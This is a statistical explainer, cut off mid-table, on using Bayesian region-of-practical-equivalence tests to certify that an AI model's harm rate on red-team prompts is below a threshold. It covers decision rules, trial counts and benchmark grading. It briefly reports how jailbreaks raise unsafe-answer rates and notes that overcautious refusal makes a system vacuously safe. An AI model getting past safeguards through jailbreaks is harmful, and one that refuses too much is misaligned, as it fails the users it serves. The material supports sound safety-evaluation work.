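# Bayesian region-of-practical-equivalence tests for certifying that an AI model's harm rate is below a threshold

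## What does it mean to certify that a model's harm rate is below a threshold?

A Bayesian test with a region of practical equivalence (ROPE) is a statistical method for deciding whether an unknown quantity falls within a range considered good enough. For an AI model, the quantity can be how often it produces harmful output, and the range runs from zero to a limit the tester fixes beforehand. The tester sends the model red-team prompts (written by people or programs to draw out harmful behaviour), counts the harmful answers, and reaches one of three verdicts: acceptable, unacceptable or undecided.

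Certifying a model means claiming, with a stated degree of confidence, that its harm rate is below a fixed limit. Comparing two models' harm rates is harder. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this with AdvBench, a popular set of 520 adversarial prompts. If an old model produces harmful output 1% of the time and its successor half as often, a test on 520 prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement. But 520 prompts without a failure are enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would almost never get through them all.

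A *trial* is one test of the model, which a judge (a person or another program) labels harmful or not harmful. Out of n trials, the judge labels k harmful. The *harm rate* θ is the unknown probability that a trial from a stated source of prompts ends in a harmful output. The *threshold* T is the highest harm rate the tester is willing to accept. The tester must write it down before testing starts, since a tester who picks T after seeing k can always find one that the model passes. A result is *clean* if k = 0.

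With a fixed list of prompts, one trial is one prompt and its answer. But if an expert attacker sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, the whole exchange is one trial, as Kaur points out. A second trial would require starting over from scratch.

### Whose rate is it?

A model's harm rate depends on more than the model. Kaur lists five things that determine it: the model, the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and with what aim) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

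A model's harm rate depends on what the requests ask for and how they are worded. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 plainly worded hazardous requests to eight models with downloadable weights, then sent the same requests again inside jailbreaks, which are rewordings that aim to get past a model's safeguards. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For requests about violent crime it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while for sexual content it fell slightly.

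The judge matters about as much. When Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, they found that it had passed 16.4% of the violating answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violating, and they warn against reading the absolute rates as precise estimates. The model also has to be defined precisely. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the benchmark, defines the system under test as the whole chain from prompt to answer, including filters, system prompt and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), and treats any change to it as a new system. A certificate therefore has to specify a configuration, a source of prompts and a judge, because readers need all three to tell which rate it covers.

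### Why the observed share does not settle it

Comparing the observed share of harmful trials, k/n, with T is unreliable when harm is rare. If each trial is independently harmful with probability θ, the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − θ)ⁿ. On AdvBench, where n = 520, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 59% chance of a clean result, which gives an observed share of exactly zero. At a harm rate of 0.01%, the chance is 95%. Two models with these rates will therefore produce the same data more often than not, even though one is ten times as likely to do harm on each trial.

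The share misleads in the other direction too. Suppose T is 0.1% and the model's true rate is 0.05%, comfortably inside the limit. On 520 prompts it still has a 23% chance of at least one harmful output, and one in 520 is 0.19%. The observed share would then sit at nearly twice the limit for a model whose true rate is half of it. (With 520 prompts the share can only be 0, 0.19%, 0.38% and so on. It has no way of landing near 0.1%.)

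Published figures can rest on counts this small. The 1.56% for violent crime above comes from 192 answers, from 24 prompts given to each of eight models, which works out to three unsafe answers. One more unsafe answer would have made the rate 2.1%, and one fewer would have made it 1.0%.

### Prior, posterior and credible interval

The tester needs a statement about the harm rate θ, and a Bayesian test provides one as a probability distribution. Suppose the tester can send 520 prompts to a model picked at random from three, with harm rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Before the tester sends any prompts, each of the three rates has a probability of one third, and this distribution is called the *prior*.

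The test comes back clean. The probability of this result is 95% for the first model, 59% for the second and about 0.5% for the third. Multiplying each model's prior probability by its figure, then rescaling so that the three add up to one, gives the *posterior* probabilities of 61%, 38% and 0.3%. The clean result nearly rules out the worst model but does little to distinguish the other two.

In reality, θ can be any number between 0 and 1, so the prior is a curve instead of three numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The height of the posterior at each θ is proportional to the height of the prior there times θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which measures how well that θ predicts the data. A *credible interval* is a range that contains a stated share, usually 95%, of the posterior.

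If a tester starts from a flat prior, which treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and the model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, then 95% of the posterior lies below a rate of 0.57%. Only 41% lies below 0.1%, so a tester with T = 0.1% should think the model is somewhat more likely than not to be over the threshold. A flat prior is a questionable choice for a model that has already been through safety training, and a different prior would give a different percentage.

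The non-Bayesian counterpart is a *confidence bound*, which the tester calculates from n and k using a method that, over many repetitions of the test, gives a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time (or whatever share the tester chose). For 520 prompts with no harmful responses, the standard method, the Clopper-Pearson bound, also gives 0.57%, or about one in 174.

### Two ways to be wrong

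A *false acceptance* is the verdict "acceptable" for a model whose θ is above T, and a *false rejection* is the verdict "unacceptable" for a model whose θ is below T. If T is 0.05% and the tester carelessly accepts every model with a clean result on 520 prompts, a model with twice the permitted harm rate passes 59% of the time. The 59% figure is then the false acceptance rate for that model.

False acceptance and false rejection harm different people. After a false acceptance, users and bystanders encounter harmful output more often than the threshold allows, and for some hazards one output may be too many. After a false rejection, the developer loses time and money on a model that was safe enough. Kaur accounts for this asymmetry with a rule that deployment makes sense only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no worse than 1 to L, where L is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided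 by the loss from a needless delay. If a missed failure is a hundred times as bad as a delay, a tester who starts from even odds needs evidence that shifts them a hundredfold. An AdvBench run with no harmful outputs shifts the odds between a 1% harm rate and a 0.5% harm rate by a factor of about 14, which is well short of that.

There is no agreed value of L for harms such as weapons instructions, but a tester who raises it without limit ends up rejecting every model. False rejections also push developers towards models that refuse too much, and, as Maple and colleagues note, a system that does nothing is vacuously safe. The third verdict, "undecided", exists partly because a tester with little data would otherwise falsely certify or falsely reject models fairly often.

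### Numerical thresholds in practice

The best-known numerical limit on a harm rate is probably the one in AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark whose prompts cover 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. A group of language models judges whether each answer violates a written standard, and the percentage of violating answers determines the tested model's grade, both overall and for each hazard.

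| Grade | Share of violating answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | at most half the reference system's share |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | from 1.5 up to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

The reference is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning ones with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Four of the five grades are relative to this reference, so they shift whenever small open models improve. Only "Excellent" uses a threshold like T.

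According to MLCommons, the benchmark has over 24,000 prompts per language, of which 12,000 are public practice prompts and 12,000 are private. The official grade is based on the private prompts, with 1,000 per hazard. Some accounts give the benchmark's size as 12,000 prompts and others as 24,000, and both are correct.

An overall "Excellent" allows 12 violating answers in 12,000. The grade depends only on the observed share, with no interval around it. If the judge made no mistakes, a system with a true rate of 0.15%, 1.5 times the limit, would still get the top grade about 9% of the time. The grades for single hazards are much less reliable. One violating answer in 1,000 is exactly 0.1%, and a system with a true rate of 0.2% would have no more than one about 41% of the time. MLCommons writes the limit as "< 0.1%" on its web pages instead, which a system tested on 1,000 prompts can meet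 only with no violating answers. Under that rule, the 41% drops to 14%.

Ghosh and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, the judge's errors, and the variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. They think the judge's errors are the largest source, and they say that a result's error band can span several grades. They argue that much of the judge's bias cancels because the same judge also scores the reference system. That is reasonable for the four relative grades, but "Excellent" is not measured against the reference system. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 500, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have a measured harm rate of about 0.2%, above the 0.1% threshold. MLCommons says in its FAQ that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgements, but more prompts only reduce the effect of random errors, not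 of systematic bias.

No system in the first English results earned the top grade, "Excellent". MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 models from around 2024: four "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Ghosh and colleagues set the limit lower than systems could then reach, as a goal. In the October 2026 jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues keep the five grades and the 0.1% limit, though "accessible" now covers models of up to 31 billion parameters. Their test without jailbreaks has 264 prompts, so a single violating answer gives a rate of 0.38%, which is above the limit. A system must therefore give no violating answers to be graded "Excellent" on that test, and one with a true rate of 0.5% would do so about 27% of the time.

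MLCommons states on its page of French results that the tests have only "negative predictive power": a good score means that the testers found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. This seems right for rare harms. By Kaur's figures, seeing no failures on 520 prompts shifts the odds between a model with a 0.1% harm rate and one with a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 1.3. For common harms, MLCommons's statement understates what a good score shows. At harm rates around 1%, seeing no failures on those prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure would be.

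Outside benchmarks, few developers or public bodies put a number on a harm rate. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, Frontier Model Forum, reports that company biosafety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, because these are easier to measure than risk. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 also does not specify the metrics that would show a model to be within acceptable risk, as MLCommons (2026) noted when announcing a planned risk label for AI systems.

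One exception is xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which covers malicious use and loss of control of the company's Grok models. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes its condition for deployment as an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The post criticizes xAI for not specifying whether the limit applies with or without jailbreaks. Because jailbreaks changed the rates above so much, it is unclear which harm rate the 5% refers to. xAI has since issued a new framework, effective 30 June 2026, so the figure is best taken as its 2025 position.

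China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is an English translation of it. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions reports that, to pass, a service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should decline. The second requirement again limits the observed failure rate to 5%, so a service that truly fails 6% of the time would meet it in more than a quarter of tests. CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are.

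Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents for frontier models and found only one result that came with the exact numbers of both harmful outputs (k) and trials (n). Without these numbers, outsiders can't test a claim against any threshold, by any method.

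## How does the test reach a verdict of acceptable, unacceptable or undecided?

A tester who has n, k and T still needs a posterior distribution for the harm rate and a rule for turning it into one of the three verdicts. The posterior comes from standard arithmetic, but the rule is more contentious, and two sensible versions can give different verdicts on the same data.

No published safety evaluation appears to certify a harm rate with a test under this name. Researchers in psychological statistics, software reliability and language model evaluation use its parts separately, and a tester would have to adapt them before combining them.

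### Kruschke's rule

The psychologist John Kruschke proposed the rule in papers of 2011 and 2013 as an alternative to significance testing. An ordinary significance test can reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair, but it can't confirm it, because the test may also miss a bias if the coin is flipped too few times. With Kruschke's rule, an analyst can either reject or confirm the hypothesis.

The analyst starts from a null value, such as 0.5 for the coin's chance of heads, and draws a ROPE around it that contains the values so close to 0.5 that the difference doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, notes that a casino needs a much narrower ROPE for its dice than a maker of board games does. The analyst then collects data, computes the posterior and finds its 95% highest density interval (HDI), the shortest interval that holds 95% of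 the posterior. Every value inside the HDI has a higher probability density than any value outside. Kazin suggests picturing a horizontal line that sinks from the peak of the posterior curve until the values where the curve is above the line hold 95% of the probability.

The verdict depends on where the HDI lies:

- If it lies entirely inside the ROPE, the analyst accepts the null value for practical purposes.
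- If it lies entirely outside the ROPE, the analyst rejects the null value.
- If it crosses an edge of the ROPE, the analyst withholds judgement.

Kazin shows all three outcomes with one simulated coin and a ROPE from 0.45 to 0.55. After 126 flips, the HDI ran from 0.551 to 0.718, so the verdict was "reject". After 598 flips, the HDI crossed an edge of the ROPE, so the test was undecided. After 804 flips, the HDI ran from 0.480 to 0.549, so the verdict was "accept". Accepting 0.5 meant that all the most credible values were close enough to 0.5, although the best estimate was 0.515. Kazin picked this sequence to show all three outcomes, but it suggests why it matters when the test stops.

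*Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, an online chapter that works through Kruschke's 2015 textbook, quotes him as saying that no ROPE is uniquely correct and that a verdict reduces the whole posterior to a single bit of information. He recommended also reporting the interval so that readers with other ROPEs could decide for themselves. Similarly, if a developer publishes n and k, a regulator who wants T = 0.1% can use a test that the developer ran with T = 1%.

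### A region that starts at zero

Lower harm rates are always better, so the ROPE runs from 0 to the threshold T and only its upper edge matters. Under the interval rule, the verdict is "acceptable" if the whole HDI lies below T, "unacceptable" if the whole HDI lies above T, and "undecided" if T falls inside it. Kruschke's ROPE surrounds a null value of interest, but this one has no null value, because a tester certifying a model only needs the harm rate to be somewhere below T.

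Most ROPEs in language-model research are two-sided and centered on a difference of zero. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used one at the UK AI Security Institute to check whether ending an evaluation early changes a model's score, regardless of how well the model scored. Scores ran from 0 to 1, the ROPE was ±0.02, and the 97% HDI for the average change across nine evaluations was −0.002 to +0.003, well inside the ROPE. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of emotional influences on language models' decisions, uses a ROPE of ±3 percentage points. It justifies that width by noting that US lending regulators look for disparities of 4 to 5 points and that nurses who triage emergency patients disagree in about 5% of cases. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark for software engineering tasks, uses a ROPE to judge whether two models perform practically the same.

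A tester who copied this layout and drew the ROPE around T itself would get confusing verdicts. Suppose T is 1% and the ROPE runs from 0.8% to 1.2%. With a flat prior, 500 prompts with no harmful responses give an HDI from 0 to 0.60%. This lies entirely outside the ROPE, so the verdict is "reject", even though the harm rate is well below the limit. A model that did harm one time in ten would also get "reject". "Accept" would mean that the model's rate is almost exactly at the limit, which hardly anyone wants to certify.

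Another design uses two limits, an unsafe rate at which a model should almost never pass and a lower, safe rate at which it should almost always pass. Between them is an indifference zone, where the tester accepts either verdict. Kaur plans red-team evaluations this way, for instance with limits of 1% and 0.5%. Some statisticians also call a ROPE an "indifference zone", which is confusing here because every rate in a ROPE from 0 to T is good enough, whereas a rate between the two limits is only one for which the tester would tolerate either verdict.

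With a single limit T, more trials never settle the matter if the model's true rate is exactly T, because the posterior narrows around T and tends to keep a good part of its mass on each side. With a gap between a safe limit and an unsafe one, enough trials will always show that the rate is below the unsafe limit or above the safe one. But the tester then has to justify two limits and run more trials. By Kaur's formulas, when the safe rate is half the unsafe one, a test with no harmful outputs needs about twice as many trials to favour the safe rate by a given factor as it needs to make the unsafe rate improbable by that factor.

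### From counts to a posterior

The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a height at θ proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, so a and b control its shape. Setting both to 1 gives the flat prior. The posterior is again the prior times θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the powers simply add up:

θᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

To update a Beta(a, b) prior on the harm rate, the tester adds the number of harmful trials, k, to a and the number of harmless trials, n − k, to b. The posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). The prior works much like a batch of imaginary trials added to the real ones, so different priors can lead to different verdicts. After 500 trials with one harmful output and a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), the posterior is Beta(2, 500), with a mean of 2/502, or about 0.40%.

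The interval rule uses the HDI of this distribution. With a flat prior, if there are no harmful outputs, the posterior is highest at zero and falls from there, so the HDI runs from zero to 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). If there are one or more harmful outputs, the posterior rises from zero to a peak at k/n and then falls, and both ends of the HDI have to be found numerically.

The posterior-mass rule uses the posterior probability that θ is at most T instead of an interval. The verdict is "acceptable" if this probability is above 95%, "unacceptable" if it is below 5%, and "undecided" otherwise. Schwaferts and Augustin (2020), in *Bayesian Decisions using Regions of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, call this the "ROPE-only" rule. They trace it to the supplement of a later paper by Kruschke, who mentions it as another example of a decision rule.

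The probability that θ is below T is the cumulative beta distribution at T, which spreadsheets include as a standard function. With a flat prior, the probability that θ is above T equals the chance that a model with a harm rate of exactly T would produce k or fewer harmful outputs in n + 1 trials. If the test found no harmful outputs, this is (1 − T)ⁿ⁺¹.

### An example with 500 trials

With T = 1%, n = 500 and a flat prior, if the model produces no harmful output, the probability that θ is above 1% is 0.99⁵⁰¹, or 0.65%, so 99.3% of the posterior lies in the ROPE. If it produces one, the tester adds the chance of exactly one harmful output in 501 trials, which is 501 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 3.29%. The total is 3.9%, so 96.1% of the posterior lies in the ROPE and the verdict is still "acceptable".

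| Harmful outputs in 500 trials | Posterior mass below 1% | Posterior-mass rule | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | acceptable | acceptable |
| 1 | 96.1% | acceptable | acceptable |
| 2 | 87.7% | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | 73.8% | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | 56.2% | undecided | undecided |
| 5 | 38.6% | undecided | undecided |
| 6 | 23.9% | undecided | undecided |
| 7 | 13.3% | undecided | undecided |
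| 8 | 6.8% | undecided | undecided |
| 9 | 3.1% | unacceptable | undecided |
| 10 | 1.3% | unacceptable | unacceptable |

The undecided band is wide. The verdict is "undecided" both for two harmful outputs in 500 (0.4%, less than half the limit) and for eight (1.6%, well over the limit). A model with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would be judged "acceptable" in only about 29% of such tests and "undecided" in nearly all the others.

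The two rules give different verdicts at nine harmful outputs. Less than 5% of the posterior (3.1%) lies below T, so the verdict under the posterior-mass rule is "unacceptable". The HDI excludes 5% of the posterior in total, split between its two ends. Because the posterior has a long right tail, most of that 5% lies above the HDI and little more than 1% lies below it. The HDI therefore starts at just under 0.9%, inside the ROPE, and the verdict under the HDI rule is "undecided". At ten harmful outputs the HDI starts at 1.002%, just above the limit.

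For a clean result with a flat prior, the two rules give "acceptable" in the same cases, whatever n and T are, because the HDI starts at zero and the 5% it leaves out is all at the top. The rules can still give different verdicts when the test is far too short for the limit. With T = 0.1% and 40 clean trials, only 4.0% of the posterior lies below T, so the posterior-mass rule gives "unacceptable", while the HDI runs from 0 to 7%, so the interval rule gives "undecided". The "unacceptable" verdict comes from the flat prior, which puts 99.9% of its mass above T before any testing.

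### Why the interval rule depends on the scale

The two rules agree on which clean results are acceptable only if the tester measures harm as a rate. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024) object in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it* that an HDI depends on the scale the analyst uses, so the verdict can change with the scale even when the data, the prior and the ROPE stay the same.

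In one example, a hamster's owners have trained it to smell whether cheese is safe to eat. It gets 32 out of 47 pieces right, and the owners agree that a success rate between 47% and 53% would count as guessing, so that range is the ROPE. One owner plots the probability of success, finds an HDI from 0.542 to 0.800, and concludes that the hamster isn't guessing. Another uses the odds of success instead. On that scale the ROPE ends at 1.128 and the HDI starts at 1.02, so they overlap and the verdict is "undecided".

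The trouble comes from probability density, which is the amount of probability per unit of scale. Stretching part of the scale spreads the same probability over a greater length, so its density falls. The HDI consists of the values with the highest density, so it ends up containing different values. Probabilities don't change, so the probability that the hamster's success rate lies in the ROPE is about 2% on either scale.

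The obvious alternative scale for harm rates is the logarithm, since people who work with rare harms often think in factors of ten. On this scale, the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is as long as the step from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose a model gives no harmful output in 400 trials, T is 1% and the prior is flat. The HDI runs from 0 to 0.74% on the rate scale, so the verdict is "acceptable", but from 0.011% to 1.18% on the log scale, so the verdict is "undecided". In both cases, 98.2% of the posterior lies below 1%.

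The log scale stretches out the lowest rates, which lowers the posterior density there. The HDI therefore leaves out about 4% of the posterior probability at the bottom, where the model would be extremely safe, and extends further up to compensate. Certifying a harm rate below 1% takes 474 clean trials on the log scale, compared with 298 on the rate scale. In the 500-trial example, a single harmful output is enough for an "undecided" verdict on the log scale.

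Etz and colleagues note that an HDI always holds 95% of the posterior, so a change of scale can move a verdict into or out of "undecided" but never from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". One could also defend the interval rule by arguing that harm rates, unlike many quantities in psychology, have a natural scale, because the expected number of harmful outputs is proportional to the rate. This argument has some merit, but a tester would need it to defend the verdict, and some other rules need no such argument.

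Besides a Bayes factor, which measures how far the data shift the odds, Etz and colleagues offer two alternatives to the HDI. One is the quantile interval, which cuts off 2.5% of the posterior at each end on any scale. With a one-sided ROPE, this interval always excludes the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, even though those harm rates are the most favorable. "Acceptable" therefore requires a 97.5% posterior probability that the harm rate is below T, rather than 95%. With 500 trials and T = 1%, zero harmful outputs would give "acceptable", one to nine would give "undecided", and ten or more would give "unacceptable".

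Their other fix is the posterior-mass rule, which looks like the better choice for harm rates. The question is whether θ is below T, and the probability that θ is below T is the most direct answer. Etz and colleagues show the difference between the rules with a trial of a programme against cannabis use among 2,190 Australian students. The original analysts applied the interval rule to an odds ratio, with a ROPE from 0.9 to 1.1. After 36 months the HDI ran from 0.12 to 0.99, overlapping the ROPE, so the result counted as ambiguous. But only 4.0% of the posterior lay in the ROPE, which is below the usual 5% cutoff for rejection. Similarly, the model with nine harmful outputs in 500 trials is undecided under the interval rule but gets a verdict under the posterior-mass rule.

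### Where the cutoffs come from

Under the posterior-mass rule a tester still has to choose the cutoffs, and 95% is only a habit. A better basis is the cost of mistakes. Suppose the tester has to either approve or refuse a model. Approving it costs something only if θ is above T, so the expected loss is P(θ > T) times the cost of a false acceptance. Refusing it costs something only if θ is at most T, so the expected loss is the remaining probability, 1 − P(θ > T), times the cost of a false rejection. L is again the first cost divided by the second. Approval then has the lower expected loss, or an equal one, when

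P(θ > T) × L ≤ 1 − P(θ > T), which means P(θ > T) ≤ 1/(1 + L).

This is Kaur's rule about the odds that a model is unsafe, written as a probability. A 95% cutoff corresponds to L = 19, which means treating a false acceptance as 19 times as bad as a false rejection. If it is 100 times as bad, the probability that θ is above T has to be below 1/101, or 0.99%. In the 500-trial example, only a run with no harmful outputs would meet that limit, because it leaves a probability of 0.65%, while a single harmful output leaves 3.9%.

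With a single value of L, the test would never return "undecided", because one action always has the lower expected loss, apart from exact ties. People rarely know L exactly, so Schwaferts and Augustin have the decision-maker state a range for it. If every value in the range favours the same action, that action is the verdict. If some values favour approval and others refusal, the verdict is "undecided".

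In their analysis, the usual policy of approving above 95% and refusing below 5% is right for someone who thinks L could be anything between 1/19 and 19. At the bottom of that range, wrongly refusing a safe model is 19 times as bad as wrongly approving a dangerous one. Few people who test models for help with violent crime would agree with that. Schwaferts and Augustin call the range arbitrary and want the decision-maker to base it on the actual decision.

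A tester who is sure that a false acceptance is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a false rejection would reach very different verdicts from the same 500 trials. The tester would accept the model if the probability that θ is above T were less than 1/101, or about 1%, and reject it if that probability were more than 1/11, or about 9.1%. The tester would accept the model after no harmful outputs, remain undecided after one, and reject it after two or more.

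But a model refused after two harmful outputs is still 88% likely to be within the limit. Refusing it may well be wise, but calling it "unacceptable", in the sense of credibly above T, would be false. It seems cleaner to use the three verdicts only for what the data show about the rate, and to state separately what the consequences of a wrong decision imply about deployment.

Schwaferts and Augustin also looked for a loss function that would justify the interval rule, but the one they found is rather artificial. The loss depends on how short the interval is, whether it contains θ, and whether the user correctly reports it as inside the ROPE, outside it or across its edge. It doesn't include the harm from approving a dangerous model.

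Their version of the posterior-mass rule assigns the same loss to every rate above T, a weakness they accept for simplicity. Approving a model with a harm rate of 1.1% therefore counts as no worse than approving one with a rate of 50%. For a model with millions of users, the harm surely grows with the rate. A tester with some idea of how fast it grows could use a loss that rises with θ, but the cutoff would then no longer be a single percentage.

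### An approval test for landing controllers

The posterior-mass rule has already been used to approve learned systems, though not language models and not under the name ROPE. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, tested controllers that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated aircraft. A landing counted as safe only if it met every limit on position, speed and pitch. The required success rate was at least 95%, equivalent to a harm rate of at most 5%.

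One test of a landing controller used a flat prior and updated a beta posterior after each simulated landing. The controller was approved if the probability that it met the requirement reached 95%, and rejected if that probability fell to 5%. Otherwise testing continued, up to 100 landings, with no verdict allowed before the 30th. Even a controller that never failed would need 58 landings for approval, and a controller could fail at most once in 100 landings and still be approved.

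Of the 12 controllers, nine were clearly too weak, one was approved with 99.0% safe landings, and two ended at "continue". One of those two landed safely 95.7% of the time. A tester who only compared that share with the 95% requirement would have approved it, but the probability that its true success rate was at least 95% was only 57%. Jiang and Yang call the remaining 43% the posterior false-approval risk, the probability, given the data, that approval would be a mistake.

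The posterior false-approval risk differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the chance that a model with a particular θ passes the test. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would pass the 500-trial test, with at most one harmful output, about 4% of the time, whatever the tester's prior. The posterior false-approval risk does depend on the prior, but it is the chance that the approval is wrong, which someone about to sign it is likely to want to know.

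Jiang and Yang don't report how often their approvals would be wrong over many repetitions, and they say this still needs checking. Their simulator is also deliberately simple. The study shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not that its 95% figure can be trusted.

### What "undecided" obliges a tester to do

Bhardwaj (2026) and Pilditch both take an undecided verdict to mean that the tester needs more evidence. A tester can easily treat it as a soft pass instead, since the test didn't find the model unsafe. Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay*, a framework for checking whether AI agents have got worse after a change, uses the verdicts pass, fail and inconclusive. In Pilditch's study of early stopping, three of the nine evaluations were undecided when taken singly. Pilditch blames two of these on pass/fail scoring, which harm tests also use, because a single pass or fail carries so little information.

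Pilditch resolved the three cases by pooling all nine evaluations, so that the clear results informed the doubtful ones. The two pass/fail cases were also equivalent under a wider ROPE of ±0.05. Neither remedy is easy to apply when certifying a harm rate. Widening the ROPE would mean raising T after seeing the data. Pooling hazards would mean assuming they behave alike, but jailbreaks affected violent crime and sexual content very differently.

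According to Kazin, an inconclusive result leaves two options, a risk assessment or more data. The most detailed rules for choosing between them come from Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. Lonkar's subject is agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools, and the question is whether a proposed change should become permanent. The agent's operators can accept it, reject it because the evidence shows that it fails a requirement, or find the evidence inconclusive. (The statistics are frequentist, with conservative bounds on average scores, but the three outcomes don't depend on that.)

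In Lonkar's scheme, operators keep the old version whether they reject a change or find the evidence inconclusive. They should still record which verdict they reached, because a developer who knows that a change failed will proceed differently from one who knows only that the sample was too small. More sampling is legitimate only if the operators planned it beforehand or use a method that stays valid when they check the data repeatedly. Otherwise, they could keep adding trials until the verdict was favourable.

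Keeping the old version is a sensible default for an update, but a new model has no old version to keep. Its developer has to either delay the release or go ahead without the test's support, and going ahead needs some other justification, such as filters, limited access or a threat assessment.

Because of this caution, Lonkar's method accepted only 53% of real improvements in a simulation with 5,000 observations per measurement and an unbiased judge. It accepted no harmful change in any of 3,000 simulated campaigns. With 20,000 observations per measurement, it accepted all the real improvements.

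The test record should give the posterior mass below the threshold along with the verdict, because "undecided" covers very different situations. After two harmful outputs in 500 trials, 88% of the posterior lies below 1%, and another 127 clean trials (trials with no harmful output) would raise that to 95%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.4% would produce 127 clean trials in a row about 60% of the time. After eight harmful outputs in 500 trials, 7% of the posterior lies below 1%, and reaching 95% would take more than 900 further clean trials. If the test plan allows an extension, extending the test makes sense for the first model, but the developer of the second would probably do better to fix the model and start a new test.

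## How many red-team trials does a verdict need?

With 500 trials, most tests of a model whose harm rate was half the threshold ended without a verdict, so a tester needs a way to choose the number of trials, n, before starting. That number depends mainly on the threshold T, which the tester picks, and the model's true harm rate θ, which the tester doesn't know. The trial counts below assume a flat prior, the posterior-mass rule with a 95% cutoff, independent trials and a judge who makes no mistakes. Correlated prompts and a fallible judge usually increase the number of trials needed.

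### The smallest test that can certify a model

A tester needs the fewest trials when none of them is harmful. After n clean trials, as in the 500-trial example, the share of the posterior that lies below T is

P(θ ≤ T) = 1 − (1 − T)ⁿ⁺¹

This reaches 95% when (1 − T)ⁿ⁺¹ falls to 0.05, so n + 1 must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − T). The numerator is about −3 and, for small T, the denominator is about −T, so the tester needs about 3/T trials.

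Statisticians call this the rule of three. Cook derives it from both a confidence interval and a flat prior in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*. In Cook's example, a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages can put the share of pages with a typo below 3/20, or 15%. The exact posterior bound is 13.3%, so the rule is slightly pessimistic for short tests, but the difference is negligible for the test sizes in this field.

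A reader asked Cook why 200 clean sentences and 200 clean pages both give a limit of 1.5%. The limits apply to different probabilities, one per sentence and one per page. Likewise, 300 clean red-team prompts give a limit of 1% on the harm rate per prompt, but a user who sends 20 prompts, each with an independent 1% chance of a harmful answer, has an 18% chance of getting at least one.

| Threshold T | Clean trials for 95% posterior mass below T | Clean trials for 99% |
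|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,955 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,571 | 460,514 |

Raising the required certainty from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while dividing the threshold T by ten takes ten times as many. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for accepting or rejecting control policies that a vendor supplies as a black box, sets the two separately because the confidence level accounts for the uncertainty of a finite sample and the threshold is the amount of risk the buyer will tolerate.

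Some evaluators already plan their samples this way. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sets a limit of 5% on the share of transcripts with a violation, and describes that limit as arbitrary. Ruling out a higher rate at 95% confidence takes 59 transcripts without a violation, or 119 if the grader misses half of the real ones. (The flat-prior test needs 58, one fewer.)

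By this measure, AILuminate's "Excellent" grade looks less well supported. If a model gives no violating answers to the 1,000 prompts for one hazard, there is still a 37% posterior probability that its violation rate is above 0.1%. On the full 12,000 prompts, a tester using the posterior-mass rule would accept at most six violating answers, half the 12 that the grade allows.

### The price of a harmful output

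One harmful output doesn't have to sink the test, but the tester needs more clean trials to make up for it. For a given k, the required n is the smallest one for which a model with a harm rate of exactly T would have at most a 5% chance of producing k or fewer harmful outputs in n + 1 trials. With T = 1%:

| Harmful outputs | Trials needed for "acceptable" | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | 0% |
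| 1 | 472 | 0.21% |
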